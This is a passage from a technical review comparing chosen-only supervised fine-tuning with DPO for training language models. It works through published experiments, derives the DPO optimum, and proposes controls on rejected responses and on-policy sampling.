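In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) ran chosen-only SFT alongside DPO from two starting points. They sampled 30 solutions to each GSM8K training problem from Llama-2-70B-Chat, then paired solutions that had the right final answer (chosen) with solutions that did not (rejected), producing 55,000 to 60,000 pairs. They built pairs in much the same way for MATH and for ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The scores are percentages of test questions answered correctly.

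| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 55.6 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| Chosen-only SFT | 65.2 | 79.8 | 16.8 |
| DPO from the starting model | 61.8 | 82.8 | 12.4 |
| Chosen-only SFT, then DPO | 60.3 | 83.5 | 10.5 |
| DPO plus an SFT term | 73.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |

The matched comparison is between chosen-only SFT and DPO from the starting model. SFT scores 3.4 points higher on GSM8K and 4.4 higher on MATH, while DPO scores 3.0 higher on ARC. The MATH difference is about six standard errors from zero, treating the two scores as independent. The other two differences are a little under two standard errors, so chance in the choice of test questions could account for a good part of each. Even so, the results are not one-sided as they were for summarisation. One likely reason is that the chosen solutions in this dataset were filtered to have correct answers,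 which is a much stronger selection than taking the better of two summaries and makes them more useful to imitate.

DPO after chosen-only SFT scored lower than chosen-only SFT alone on both mathematics benchmarks, by 4.9 and 6.3 points, so extra training doesn't always help the DPO arm. Pang and colleagues observed that the probability of the chosen solutions fell during DPO on GSM8K, especially when DPO followed SFT, and suggested that this may explain the poor scores.

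Pang and colleagues' own method adds the SFT loss on the chosen response, divided by the response's length, to the DPO loss. It beat both plain methods on all three benchmarks. On GSM8K it reached 73.1 with or without a preceding SFT stage, so the benefit comes from the SFT term during DPO. More data did not close the gap, since doubling the number of examples raised chosen-only SFT only from 65.2 to 66.9.

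The added term doesn't always help. In *Building Math Agents*, including it lowered performance, even though it raised the final probability of the chosen responses. The paper's explanation is that the term helps when the SFT checkpoint is substantially undertrained. If so, the term's effect again depends on the starting checkpoint, because a model that has not finished learning from SFT benefits from more of it during DPO.

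Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) also tried training on good examples alone in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, and people sometimes cite the result as evidence for DPO. Their model, based on Llama 2 70B, wrote responses to new prompts and graded its own responses out of five. After DPO on 3,964 pairs of these responses, the model won 55.5% of comparisons with its starting checkpoint and lost 11.7%; the rest were ties. For SFT, they added 11,254 responses with a perfect grade to the original SFT data. The resulting model won 29% of comparisons with the SFT baseline and lost 30%.

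The two arms are not matched. The SFT arm used responses with a grade of five, whereas the chosen response in a DPO pair was the best of four, whatever its grade. The SFT arm also mixed the new examples with the old data, while the DPO arm started from a finished SFT checkpoint and trained only on new pairs. Yuan and colleagues report that they tuned the mixture and found no configuration that helped, so poor tuning is a less likely explanation. The result is evidence against one way of using self-graded data for SFT. Continuing SFT from the same checkpoint on the chosen responses from the 3,964 pairs would have tested the effect of the loss.

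### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

In *Supervising the search process produces reliable and generalizable information-seeking agents*, Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2025) report one of the better-matched recent experiments. They studied search agents, which are models that answer a question by issuing search queries and reading the results. They collected judgements of individual actions, such as a query or a final answer, on 1,000 training questions from a general or a medical dataset. SFT trained the model to imitate the preferred action at each step, DPO trained it to favour that action over a less preferred one, and PPO used a reward model fitted to the same preferences. All three started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and SFT and DPO both used LoRA.

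Xiong and colleagues repeated this for six agent designs. Three of them never choose a search query. They answer directly, answer after reasoning, or search once with the original question. SFT was enough for these designs, and it slightly outperformed DPO in an earlier version of the study. The other three choose what to search for over several steps, and DPO was clearly better than SFT for them. The largest gain was for the team's own design, Re²Search, where DPO raised F1, a measure of overlap with the correct answer, by an average of 3.92% over baselines.

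SFT and DPO use the same data source, base model and form of training here, but which method performs better still depends on the task. Xiong and colleagues argue that most possible searches are useless, so an agent gains from learning which ones to avoid. That is plausible, but the agent's design also changes the training data. The single-step agents learn only from final answers, while the multi-step agents also learn from queries, and probably from more examples per question. Separately training a multi-step agent on its answers alone and on its queries alone could distinguish between these explanations.

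Together with the results of Geng and colleagues on pairs from weak models, this makes a reasonable case that DPO has the advantage when imitating the chosen responses would help little. Many other recent papers compare SFT with SFT followed by DPO, so their gains are harder to interpret.

*Sequent-Prover* (2026) trains models for formal reasoning that software can check, using DPO as a further training stage after SFT. Its smallest model solved 7,213 problems at least once both after SFT and after DPO, 25 only after DPO, and 8 only after SFT. The gains from the DPO stage were mostly in reliability. For the 27-billion-parameter model, the proportion of answers that passed verification rose by 4.6 percentage points, and the proportion of problems solved on all four attempts rose by 1.2 points. Longer SFT can also make a model's answers more consistent, so without a comparison model given continued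 SFT, one can't say how much of the gain in reliability is due to the preference loss.

*Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO* (2025) includes three of the four runs, on OPT-350M, a very small model. DPO alone did not surpass SFT, but DPO after SFT did. The paper infers from this improvement that DPO has "inherent alignment capabilities". The missing run, SFT for twice as long, would test this inference. The result for DPO alone is also weak evidence about the loss, because the base model often produced empty or poor responses and the chosen and rejected responses in many pairs were equally harmful.

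Comparing DPO models indirectly, by their win rates against a shared baseline, can also mislead. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, the model trained with SFT and DPO had a nominally lower win rate against the untrained baseline (45.8%) than the SFT-only model. It led when assessors compared the two directly, but that result was inconclusive. A direct comparison on the same prompts is the more reliable way to measure the difference between two models.

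A small sonnet experiment in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) comes close to the missing control, though apparently not by design. It used only 131 sonnets for training and scored the output by chrF, which measures overlap with a reference text in short runs of characters. SFT on all the sonnets followed by DPO on pairs built from the same sonnets scored 41.94, a gain of 0.19 over SFT alone. Using half the sonnets for SFT and the other half for DPO scored 41.74, a gain of 0.28 over SFT on the first half alone.

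DPO produced a larger gain on sonnets that the model had not yet seen, but only because the model started from a lower score. The reported gains imply that the model scored 41.46 after SFT on half of the sonnets and 41.75 after SFT on all of them. Using the second half for DPO instead brought the score to 41.74. With so little data, a difference of a few tenths means almost nothing.

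## What the rejected responses contribute

Chosen-only SFT discards the rejected response in every preference pair. Two studies trained the same open model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, and reached seemingly opposite conclusions about the value of these rejected responses. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, conclude that the quality of the chosen responses matters much more than the quality of the rejected ones. Geng and colleagues conclude that DPO can improve a model even when the chosen responses are no better than the model's own, provided that the rejected responses are worse than the chosen ones.

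### The model that minimises the DPO loss

Pan and colleagues derive a formula for the model that DPO would reach with unlimited data and training, assuming that the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt come independently from two distributions, $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$. Their proof uses functional derivatives, but looking at two responses at a time gives the same result.

Call the two responses $a$ and $b$. The dataset contains them with $a$ as the chosen one in proportion to $\pi_w(a)\pi_l(b)$, and with $b$ as the chosen one in proportion to $\pi_w(b)\pi_l(a)$. For these two responses, the DPO loss is an ordinary logistic regression. The model's estimate of the probability that $a$ is the chosen one is $\sigma(\beta[\Delta(a)-\Delta(b)])$, where $\Delta$ is the log-ratio to the reference model, and the loss is lowest when this estimate equals the true share. That happens when

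$$\beta\,[\Delta(a)-\Delta(b)]=\log\frac{\pi_w(a)\,\pi_l(b)}{\pi_w(b)\,\pi_l(a)}=\log\frac{\pi_w(a)}{\pi_l(a)}-\log\frac{\pi_w(b)}{\pi_l(b)}.$$

Setting $\Delta(y)=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi_w(y)}{\pi_l(y)}$ plus a constant satisfies this condition for every pair at once. Writing out $\Delta$ then gives the optimum:

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

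The optimum for SFT on the chosen responses is $\pi_w$, which does not depend on the reference model or the rejected responses. An example with three possible responses shows the difference.

| | Response A | Response B | Response C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Chosen responses (also the SFT optimum) | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Rejected responses | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Ratio of chosen to rejected | 1.5 | 1 | 0.33 |
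| DPO optimum, $\beta=1$ | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.06 |
| DPO optimum, $\beta=0.5$ | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| DPO optimum, $\beta=0.1$ | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

With $\beta=1$, multiplying the reference probabilities by the ratios gives 0.75, 0.30 and 0.067, and dividing these by their total of 1.117 gives the row in the table. With $\beta=0.5$, the ratios are first squared. With $\beta=0.1$, a common setting, they are first raised to the tenth power, which turns a mild preference for A into near certainty.

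The two optima coincide when $\beta$ is 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model, because $\pi_{\text{ref}}\cdot\pi_w/\pi_{\text{ref}}=\pi_w$. In the example, rejected responses with the distribution (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) would give DPO the optimum (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The optima no longer match at lower values of $\beta$, and with $\beta=0.1$ the same rejected responses give (0.91, 0.09, 0.00).

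The chosen distribution enters the formula only through its ratio to the rejected one, so the formula does not support Pan and colleagues' inference that the quality of the chosen responses fundamentally limits DPO. Suppose that A is the best response and C the worst, and that the probabilities of A, B and C are (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) in the chosen distribution and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) in the rejected one. Both distributions are worse than the reference model. SFT on the chosen responses would lower the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.4, while DPO with $\beta=1$ would raise it to 0.70. The formula therefore allows the kind of gain that Geng and colleagues report.

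It is a better guide to the direction of training than to the result. If a judge always ranks $a$ above $b$, the choices are not independent and the dataset never contains the reverse order, so no finite gap minimises the loss. Real datasets also tend to have only one or a few pairs per prompt, and training stops well short of the optimum.

Pan and colleagues' companion theorem, that a response keeps its probability during DPO if it appears in no comparison, is harder to defend. The proof treats the log-ratio of each response as a separate quantity, but in a real model all responses share the same weights and their probabilities must add up to one. The experiment with bold headings is a counterexample, because the trained model averaged 81 headings although no training response had more than three.

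### Rejected responses sampled during training

Pan and colleagues also analyse a version of DPO in which the chosen responses stay fixed and the current model generates new rejected responses during training. In this version, the part of the gradient that comes from the rejected responses nearly vanishes.

While the implied rewards are close to zero, every pair has a weight of about one half. The rejected half of the gradient is then proportional to the average of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ over the rejected responses. If those responses come from $\pi_\theta$ itself, that average is

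$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta 1=0.$$

In other words, pushing down a model's responses in proportion to how often it gives them has no net direction. To the next order of approximation, what remains is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}\approx\frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla_\theta\Big(\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}+\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big),$$

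which is SFT on the chosen responses with a weak pull towards the reference model. The approximation needs a small $\beta$, and it needs fresh samples. A fixed file of responses from the starting model meets the condition only at the start of training.

To test this, Pan and colleagues trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT on the best available responses to two sets of prompts, using either continued SFT or DPO with fresh rejected samples. On UltraFeedback prompts, the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 12.7 to 35.8 with SFT and to 37.6 with DPO. On prompts from Open Assistant 2, a smaller dataset of conversations, it rose to 18.7 with SFT and 19.0 with DPO. Across five benchmarks and both datasets, DPO was ahead in nine of the ten comparisons, but never by more than 1.8 points. The paper gives only one learning rate for each method, so a lead this small could come from tuning.

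### Changing one side of the pair

The cancellation does not hold for most DPO datasets, because their rejected responses are fixed. To study this case, Pan and colleagues took five responses to each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts and used a reward model to sort them into tiers from best to worst. In one set of runs they kept the best response as the chosen one and varied the rejected one, and in the other they kept the worst response as the rejected one and varied the chosen one. They used $\beta=0.1$ and averaged each result over three seeds.

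The table gives the reward model's average scores for the responses (higher is better) and the test results. The last column is the mean score on GSM8K, MMLU (knowledge), IFEval (instruction following) and TruthfulQA (resistance to common misconceptions).

| Training | Score of chosen | Score of rejected | AlpacaEval 2 | Mean of four others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 12.7 | 65.0 |
| DPO, best over high | −0.93 | −3.22 | 33.6 | 69.1 |
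| DPO, best over medium | −0.93 | −4.18 | 34.2 | 69.9 |
| DPO, best over low | −0.93 | −4.90 | 34.5 | 69.9 |
| DPO, best over worst | −0.93 | −8.54 | 36.5 | 71.2 |
| DPO, high over worst | −3.22 | −8.54 | 30.9 | 70.4 |
| DPO, medium over worst | −4.18 | −8.54 | 26.7 | 68.6 |
| DPO, low over worst | −4.90 | −8.54 | 25.8 | 68.3 |
| SFT on best | −0.93 | – | 35.8 | 68.1 |
| DPO, best over fresh samples | −0.93 | Changes | 37.6 | 68.6 |

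On AlpacaEval, the quality of the chosen response matters more. Raising it from low to best adds 10.7 points, while lowering the rejected response from high to worst adds 2.9. The change to the rejected response is larger on the reward model's scale (5.3 units against 4.0), so per unit, improving the chosen response adds about five times as much. The pattern is the same for Open Assistant 2, with gains of 5.7 and 1.3 points.

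The results on the other four benchmarks are less one-sided. The same two changes add about 3 and 2 points on UltraFeedback, and 2.4 and 0.3 points on Open Assistant 2. Pan and colleagues find no steady trend in the effect of the rejected responses' quality. That is true of some benchmarks, but on UltraFeedback the AlpacaEval score rises each time the quality of the rejected responses drops.

The paper does not compare the SFT row with the four DPO runs that used the same chosen responses. On AlpacaEval, SFT on the best responses beats three of those runs. On the other four benchmarks, its mean is lower than that of all four runs, and 3.1 points lower than best-over-worst. DPO with fresh samples stays close to SFT on these four benchmarks, as the theory predicts. So the extra gain on them seems to require fixed, poor rejected responses, whose effect does not cancel.

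### The size of the gap

Raising the quality of the chosen responses while the rejected ones stay fixed also widens the quality gap between the two. Pan and colleagues therefore built six more datasets from UltraFeedback to separate the effect of the chosen responses' quality from the effect of the gap. Two of these datasets reuse another dataset's chosen responses and change only the rejected ones.

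| Score of chosen | Gap to rejected | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0 |
| −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6 |
| −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2 |
| −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4 |
| −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3 |
| −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3 |

When the chosen responses are identical, a wider quality gap between chosen and rejected responses adds 1.4 points in one case and 0.8 in the other. Better chosen responses add 8.7 points (33.0 against 24.3) or 7.1 (28.4 against 21.3) when the gaps are similar. The paper also reports that a wider gap adds 4.6 and 3.0 points with the quality of the chosen responses supposedly held constant. The comparisons with identical chosen responses are better evidence, because in these other two the dataset with the wider gap also has better chosen responses.

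The smallest gap in the test is 1.34. The result therefore shows that widening an adequate gap adds little, but not whether DPO would do as well with a zero or negative gap.

In a last experiment, Pan and colleagues changed a tenth or a fifth of the pairs to include a response from the starting model. For each selected prompt, the model wrote eight responses and the reward model picked the best. If that response scored higher than the existing chosen one, it became the chosen response and the old chosen response became the rejected one. Otherwise, it replaced the rejected response.

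With the best chosen responses, this raised the AlpacaEval score from 34.5 to 39.4 at 10% and to 39.2 at 20%. With medium-quality chosen responses, the score was 27.7 at 10% and 27.4 at 20%. The paper compares these two scores with a baseline of 25.8, but that is the score of the low-over-worst run. Compared with the medium-over-worst run, which scored 26.7, the gain at 10% is 1.0 point instead of 1.9.

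The procedure can also improve the chosen responses, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the rejected ones. But few of the model's own responses are likely to have beaten the best existing ones. If most of them ended up as rejected responses, changing the source of a tenth of the rejected responses gained 4.9 points, while varying their quality across its whole range gained only 2.9.

### Gains from weak pairs

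Geng and colleagues tested the zero and negative gaps missing from those datasets. In the heading experiment, pairs with equal numbers of headings had almost no effect, and reversed pairs, with two headings chosen over three, lowered the average from 5.9 to 1.1. The jump to 81 therefore depended on the direction of the difference and was not a general effect of running DPO.

A second experiment fixed the quality of the chosen responses at the model's own level. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 50,000 prompts, and so did the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The larger model then trained on its own answers in three ways.

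| Training | Average over eight benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 63.9 |
| SFT on its own answers | 62.7 |
| DPO, its own answers over the smaller model's | 64.3 |
| DPO, the smaller model's answers over its own | 63.2 |

A gain of 0.4 points could be chance, but the results fall in the order Geng and colleagues predicted. The two DPO runs also differ by 1.1 points, although they saw the same text.

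To vary the gap, they paired seven Qwen 2.5 models in all 21 ways, always treating the larger model's response as the chosen one, and trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT on each dataset. GPT-4o graded samples of the responses on a scale of 1 to 5. Performance rose as the average gap grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. This agrees with the small effect that Pan and colleagues found when they widened gaps that were already large, though the two grading scales aren't comparable.

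There were two exceptions to the trend. Chosen responses from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which scores 11.4 points below Tülu-3-8B-SFT on average, improved Tülu-3-8B-SFT by 2.1 points, less than expected from the gap. Training Tülu-3-8B-SFT to prefer the 72-billion-parameter model's responses to those of the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model made it worse. In those runs, the probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected responses fell. Geng and colleagues suspect that training suppressed good behaviour because even the rejected responses were much better than Tülu-3-8B-SFT's own.

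They also prove a version of their claim for a much simpler learner, a linear classifier that a weight vector defines. The classifier, the student, learns to prefer the labels of one teacher to those of a less accurate teacher. On average, each training step moves the student's weights in the direction

$$\frac{\theta_c}{\|\theta_c\|}-\frac{\theta_r}{\|\theta_r\|},$$

where $\theta_c$ and $\theta_r$ are the weights of the better and the worse teacher. Because the first vector is closer in angle to the true weights $\theta^*$, the difference always points partly towards $\theta^*$, even if both teachers are less accurate than the student. It also contains the teachers' errors. In high dimensions these are mostly unrelated to the student's own errors, so a moderate amount of training helps before they build up. For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, more than 2,000 dimensions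 are enough for at least nine in ten such pairs of teachers to help. The proof leaves out DPO's reference model and its weighting of pairs, so it explains why weak pairs can help without predicting how much they will.

### Which part of a wrong answer to reject

In an earlier study of mathematics problems, *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) found that the form of the rejected response can determine whether DPO helps. They trained DeepSeek-Math-7B and Llama2-7B on problems and solutions written by GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, then used DPO to contrast correct solutions with incorrect ones from the model they had just trained.

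DPO did not improve on SFT when the rejected responses were whole incorrect solutions, even with a tuned $\beta$. A wrong solution often contains several correct steps, and DPO lowers the probability of those steps along with the mistake.

Per-step DPO instead cuts each incorrect solution off at the step where it goes wrong. The model writes several continuations from each step, and the share that reach the right answer estimates the solution's chance of success from there. The rejected response ends at the first step with the lowest estimate. DPO with these truncated responses performed as well as SFT trained on about eight times as many synthetic problems.

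The two kinds of DPO differ mainly in where the rejected response stops, so comparing them is more informative than the factor of eight. Both use correct solutions as the chosen responses and the same model's mistakes as the rejected ones. The comparison with SFT is less controlled, because per-step DPO adds a training stage and needs many extra samples to find the bad steps.

### Whether the chosen responses beat the model's own

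The quality of the chosen responses relative to the model's own explains much of the conflict between Pan and colleagues' findings and Geng and colleagues'. Pan and colleagues' best responses are far better than those of Tülu-3-8B-SFT, since imitating them raises its AlpacaEval score from 12.7 to 35.8. Imitation can therefore improve the model a lot, and the rejected responses can add only a little on that benchmark. In Geng and colleagues' experiments with weak pairs, the chosen responses are no better than the model's own, so imitating them gains nothing or does harm, and any improvement from DPO has to come from the contrast between chosen and rejected responses.

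The mathematics results also fit this reading. The model had already gone through SFT on the strong solutions before DPO began, so training it further towards them added less, and the result depended on the rejected responses.

A single study could easily test this explanation. Pan and colleagues report SFT only on the best responses. Running it also on the high, medium and low tiers would show at what quality imitation stops helping. DPO on low-over-worst pairs more than doubled the AlpacaEval score, to 25.8. If SFT on the low responses raised the score nearly as much, those responses were still better than the model's own and the contrast was not needed. If SFT did not raise the score, the gain came from the contrast, and the two studies agree.

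Geng and colleagues found that DPO stops benefiting from better chosen responses once these reach the model's own level, but in Pan and colleagues' runs the AlpacaEval score keeps rising up to the top tier of chosen responses. The benchmarks may explain part of this disagreement. AlpacaEval is only one of the eleven benchmarks that Geng and colleagues average, and on the other four that Pan and colleagues use, the rise is about 3 points. The losses also differ. Geng and colleagues divide each log-ratio by the length of the response, while Pan and colleagues use the original DPO formula.

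The other problem is that DPO can do harm when both responses in a pair come from strong models. Responses from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model are better than those of Tülu-3-8B-SFT, and SFT on them helps, but DPO that prefers them to slightly weaker responses can make the model worse. The result therefore depends on whether the rejected responses are worse than the model's own, as well as on whether the chosen ones are better.

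### Controls on the rejected side

DPO on a set of pairs differs from chosen-only SFT in several ways. It trains the model on more text, it uses a judge's verdict at every step, and half of its gradient lowers the probability of the rejected responses. The choice of control determines which of these differences remain.

| Control | What it tests | Status |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on both responses | Whether seeing more text explains the gain | Run on UltraFeedback in *Small-Margin Preferences* |
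| DPO on pairs of equal quality | Whether a gap is necessary | Run by Geng and colleagues for headings |
| DPO on reversed pairs | Whether the direction of the preference matters | Run by Geng and colleagues for headings and general quality |
| DPO on pairs with shuffled labels | Whether DPO has effects that don't depend on the preferences | Proposal |
| DPO with one half of the gradient removed for part of training | What each half adds at that stage | Run by Wang and colleagues |
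| The same for the whole of training, at several update sizes | What each half adds overall | Proposal |

The optimum of SFT on both responses is an equal mixture of the chosen and rejected distributions. In the worked example, that mixture is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the same as the reference model, so this control would leave the model unchanged. The control's low score on UltraFeedback makes it unlikely that DPO leads there because it trains on extra text.

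Shuffling the labels means deciding by coin toss which response in each pair counts as chosen, while keeping the text, the loss and the number of steps the same. Each response is then equally likely to be on either side, so the ratio in the formula is 1 and the optimum is the reference model. If a benchmark score still rose after such training, the preferences could not be the reason. Reversing the pairs can't serve the same purpose, because reversed pairs still carry information about the preferences, but in the wrong direction.

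Shuffling only some of the labels would show how much the result depends on their accuracy. If a judge always prefers $a$ to $b$, the loss is minimised by an infinite gap in log-ratios. Flipping a fifth of the labels at random reduces that gap to $\log(0.8/0.2)/\beta$, or about 14 with $\beta=0.1$. When Geng and colleagues replaced their labels, which were based on model size, with verdicts from GPT-4o, 19.5% of the pairs changed order, but the average score barely moved, from 63.4 to 62.9. Those pairs were probably close calls, however, so random errors at the same rate could lower the score more.

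The third kind of control acts on the gradient. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, split the DPO loss into two parts with the same gradient as the whole:

$$\mathcal{L}^{+}=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\omega\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\big],\qquad \mathcal{L}^{-}=\mathbb{E}\big[\omega\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big].$$

The weight $\omega$ is $\beta$ times the weight that DPO gives the pair, and it is treated as a constant when computing the gradient. Without $\mathcal{L}^{-}$, training no longer directly lowers the probability of the rejected response, but the method is still not quite chosen-only SFT, because $\omega$ depends on that response.

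Wang and colleagues first asked which half of the loss moves the model towards its final behaviour. They collected the fully trained model's answers to new prompts, then calculated whether a small step on each half of the loss at earlier checkpoints would make those answers more likely. For prompts like the training ones, the positive half accounted for most of the movement towards the final answers. For prompts from a different dataset, the positive half moved the model towards its final answers early in training while the negative half moved it away, and later this reversed.

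They then removed each half during the period when it pointed away from the final answers. They trained Pythia-2.8B either without the negative half up to step 3,000 or without the positive half from step 6,000, and did the same with Qwen3-1.7B at earlier steps. Both removals lowered the win rate on AlpacaEval, and they conclude that each half usefully restrains the other.

They did not rescale the half that remained, which weakens that conclusion. Removing one half also changes the size of the update, so a lower win rate after a fixed number of steps could partly mean that the model had learned less. Another of their experiments gives some reason to suspect this. It used a schedule that shifts the emphasis from the positive half to the negative half, doubling one and dropping the other at the extremes. With Qwen3-1.7B, their chosen schedule uses only the positive half for the first 100 steps,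 and the final model still beat ordinary DPO. Alternative schedules gave win rates of 83.6% to 87.9% for that model, against 72.1% for DPO. These win rates are not corrected for length, so longer answers may account for some of the gain.

A cleaner experiment would train the same checkpoint on the full loss, on the positive half alone and on the negative half alone, with several learning rates for each. Adding a chosen-only SFT run would isolate the effect of the weight $\omega$, since that run differs from the positive-half run only in the weighting. Repeating all four runs with chosen responses that are better than the model's own outputs, and again with worse ones, would test whether the negative half matters most when the model has little to gain from imitating the chosen responses.

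## Who wrote the responses, and whether the model itself did

Whether imitation can improve a model depends on how the chosen responses compare with the ones it already writes. That comparison combines two properties that papers often treat as one. Source quality is how good the author is, whether a person, a weak model or a strong one. Policy status is whether the author is the model being trained. For example, answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct have the same source quality whichever model trains on them, but they are on-policy only for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

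Policy status and response quality tend to change together. For example, a team that replaces a public dataset with its model's own samples changes the policy status and usually the quality too. Both SFT and DPO can use responses of any policy status, and the table lists a method for each combination.

| Author of the responses | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| The model, with new samples throughout training | Repeated rounds of sampling, keeping the best and training on them | Online DPO, which ranks new samples and trains on the new pairs |
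| The model, in one batch before training | SFT on the model's own best samples | DPO on self-generated pairs |
| Partly the model, partly someone else | SFT on a mixture | DPO with a teacher's answer as chosen and the model's own as rejected |
| Someone else | SFT on a teacher's answers | DPO on a fixed public dataset such as UltraFeedback |

Two methods in the same row differ in the loss, and two in the same column differ in policy status. Many published comparisons change both at once. Li's trained SFT on the reference solutions and DPO on pairs the model generated itself. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), a study of question answering, also changed both. Its DPO baseline used the dataset's correct answer as the chosen response and the model's most frequent wrong answer as the rejected one, all collected in advance. Its SFT baseline drew five new samples per question in each of up to 15 rounds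 and trained on a correct one. A gap between those baselines could come from the loss, who wrote the correct responses, or the repeated sampling.

Loose use of the term "off-policy" adds to the confusion. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026) calls DPO off-policy because it learns from a static dataset. DPO is usually run this way, but its loss can be computed on any preference pairs, and the model itself may have written the responses in the static dataset.

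### Fresh samples and negative gradients

In 2024, Tajwar and colleagues classified training methods by two main features: whether the method draws new samples from the model during training, and whether it has a negative gradient, which actively lowers the probability of some responses. Chosen-only SFT has neither feature, and DPO on a fixed dataset has only the negative gradient. The version of reward-weighted regression (RWR) that draws new samples has only the sampling, because it is SFT with more weight on better samples. PPO and online DPO have both features.

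They tested the methods on tasks where they knew how likely the best responses were under the reference model. The smallest task was a bandit problem, a toy version of language generation with 100 possible tokens and ten-token responses. Its reward peaked either among tokens that the reference model rarely produced or among common ones. In three language tasks, the reward depended only on length. The first rewarded the shortest possible answers, which the reference model rarely gave. The second rewarded answers close to the average length. The third again rewarded short answers, but 95% of the responses in its preference data were cut short, so the data differed from the reference model's own output.

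The table shows results for the tasks where the best responses were unlikely at the start. The bandit runs used IPO, a method closely related to DPO.

| Method | New samples | Negative gradient | Bandit reward (higher is better) | Answer length (lower is better) | Answer length, skewed data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO or IPO on fixed data | No | Yes | 0.82 | 1.0 | 11.8 |
| RWR | Yes | No | 0.88 | 65.5 | 15.8 |
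| PPO | Yes | Yes | 0.92 | 20.5 | 15.8 |
| Online DPO or IPO | Yes | Yes | 0.92 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

Having both features worked best, but neither was consistently more important. In the bandit problem, RWR beat IPO on fixed data. In the ordinary short-answer task, DPO reached the shortest answers without new samples, while RWR remained far behind even with them. The first three results on skewed data vary too much between runs to rank.

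When the target was the average length, all the methods performed about equally well, including chosen-only SFT. This is the main evidence for their claim that supervised training on fixed data can be enough if the reference model already gives good responses a high probability. Meeting that condition doesn't guarantee equal performance, since IPO kept a small lead over the supervised methods in the bandit problem with common tokens as the target.

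Tajwar and colleagues also compared DPO with chosen-only SFT on two realistic datasets, using a reward model as the judge. For AlpacaFarm, a benchmark for preference training, the reference model Pythia-1.4B wrote both responses to each prompt. For UltraFeedback, other models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, wrote the responses, and the trained model was Mistral 7B. DPO improved more than chosen-only SFT on both datasets, so it seems able to lead whether or not the model itself wrote the responses. Comparing the size of the lead across the datasets can't show whether the source of the responses matters, because the base model and the prompts also differed. The hyperparameter search also covered 20 settings for DPO and only 4 for SFT.

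Their theory contrasts two ways to move a model $p$ towards an ideal distribution $q$. SFT on responses from $q$ minimises $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$, and on-policy methods minimise $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$. If each response has its own adjustable score, one step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the log-probability of a response $y$ by

$$\text{SFT: }\;\eta\,[q(y)-p(y)],\qquad \text{on-policy: }\;\eta\,p(y)\Big[\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}+\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\Big],$$

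plus a constant that is the same for every response. Suppose that the model gives three responses probabilities of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01, while the ideal probabilities are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. SFT pushes the third response up by $0.79\eta$. The on-policy step pushes it up by only $0.06\eta$, because the factor $p(y)$ is so small. Imitation is much the faster way to learn a rare good response, provided that someone else can supply it.

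This seems to contradict the finding that fresh samples help most when good responses are unlikely. But Tajwar and colleagues' theorem favours the on-policy step only when a response already has appreciable probability. Their tasks also give partial credit, so a model can reach very short answers through a series of slightly shorter ones.

When answers are marked only right or wrong, a model's own new responses may contain almost nothing to learn from. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to predict the products of chemical reactions. The model got only 1.2% right before training, so they began with SFT on the written reasoning of a much stronger model, Kimi K3, which raised accuracy to 31.0%. The model produced enough correct answers to learn from its own only after this step.

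### Upgrading the teacher

DPO can appear to have an advantage over SFT when the preferences come from a stronger model than the demonstrations. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, studied pipelines in which strong models replace human annotators. Such a model can be a teacher, which writes responses for SFT, or a critic, which picks the better of two responses for DPO. Common SFT datasets of the time contained answers from GPT-3.5, while preference labels came from the stronger GPT-4. A gain after the DPO stage could therefore come from DPO itself or from the first use of GPT-4.

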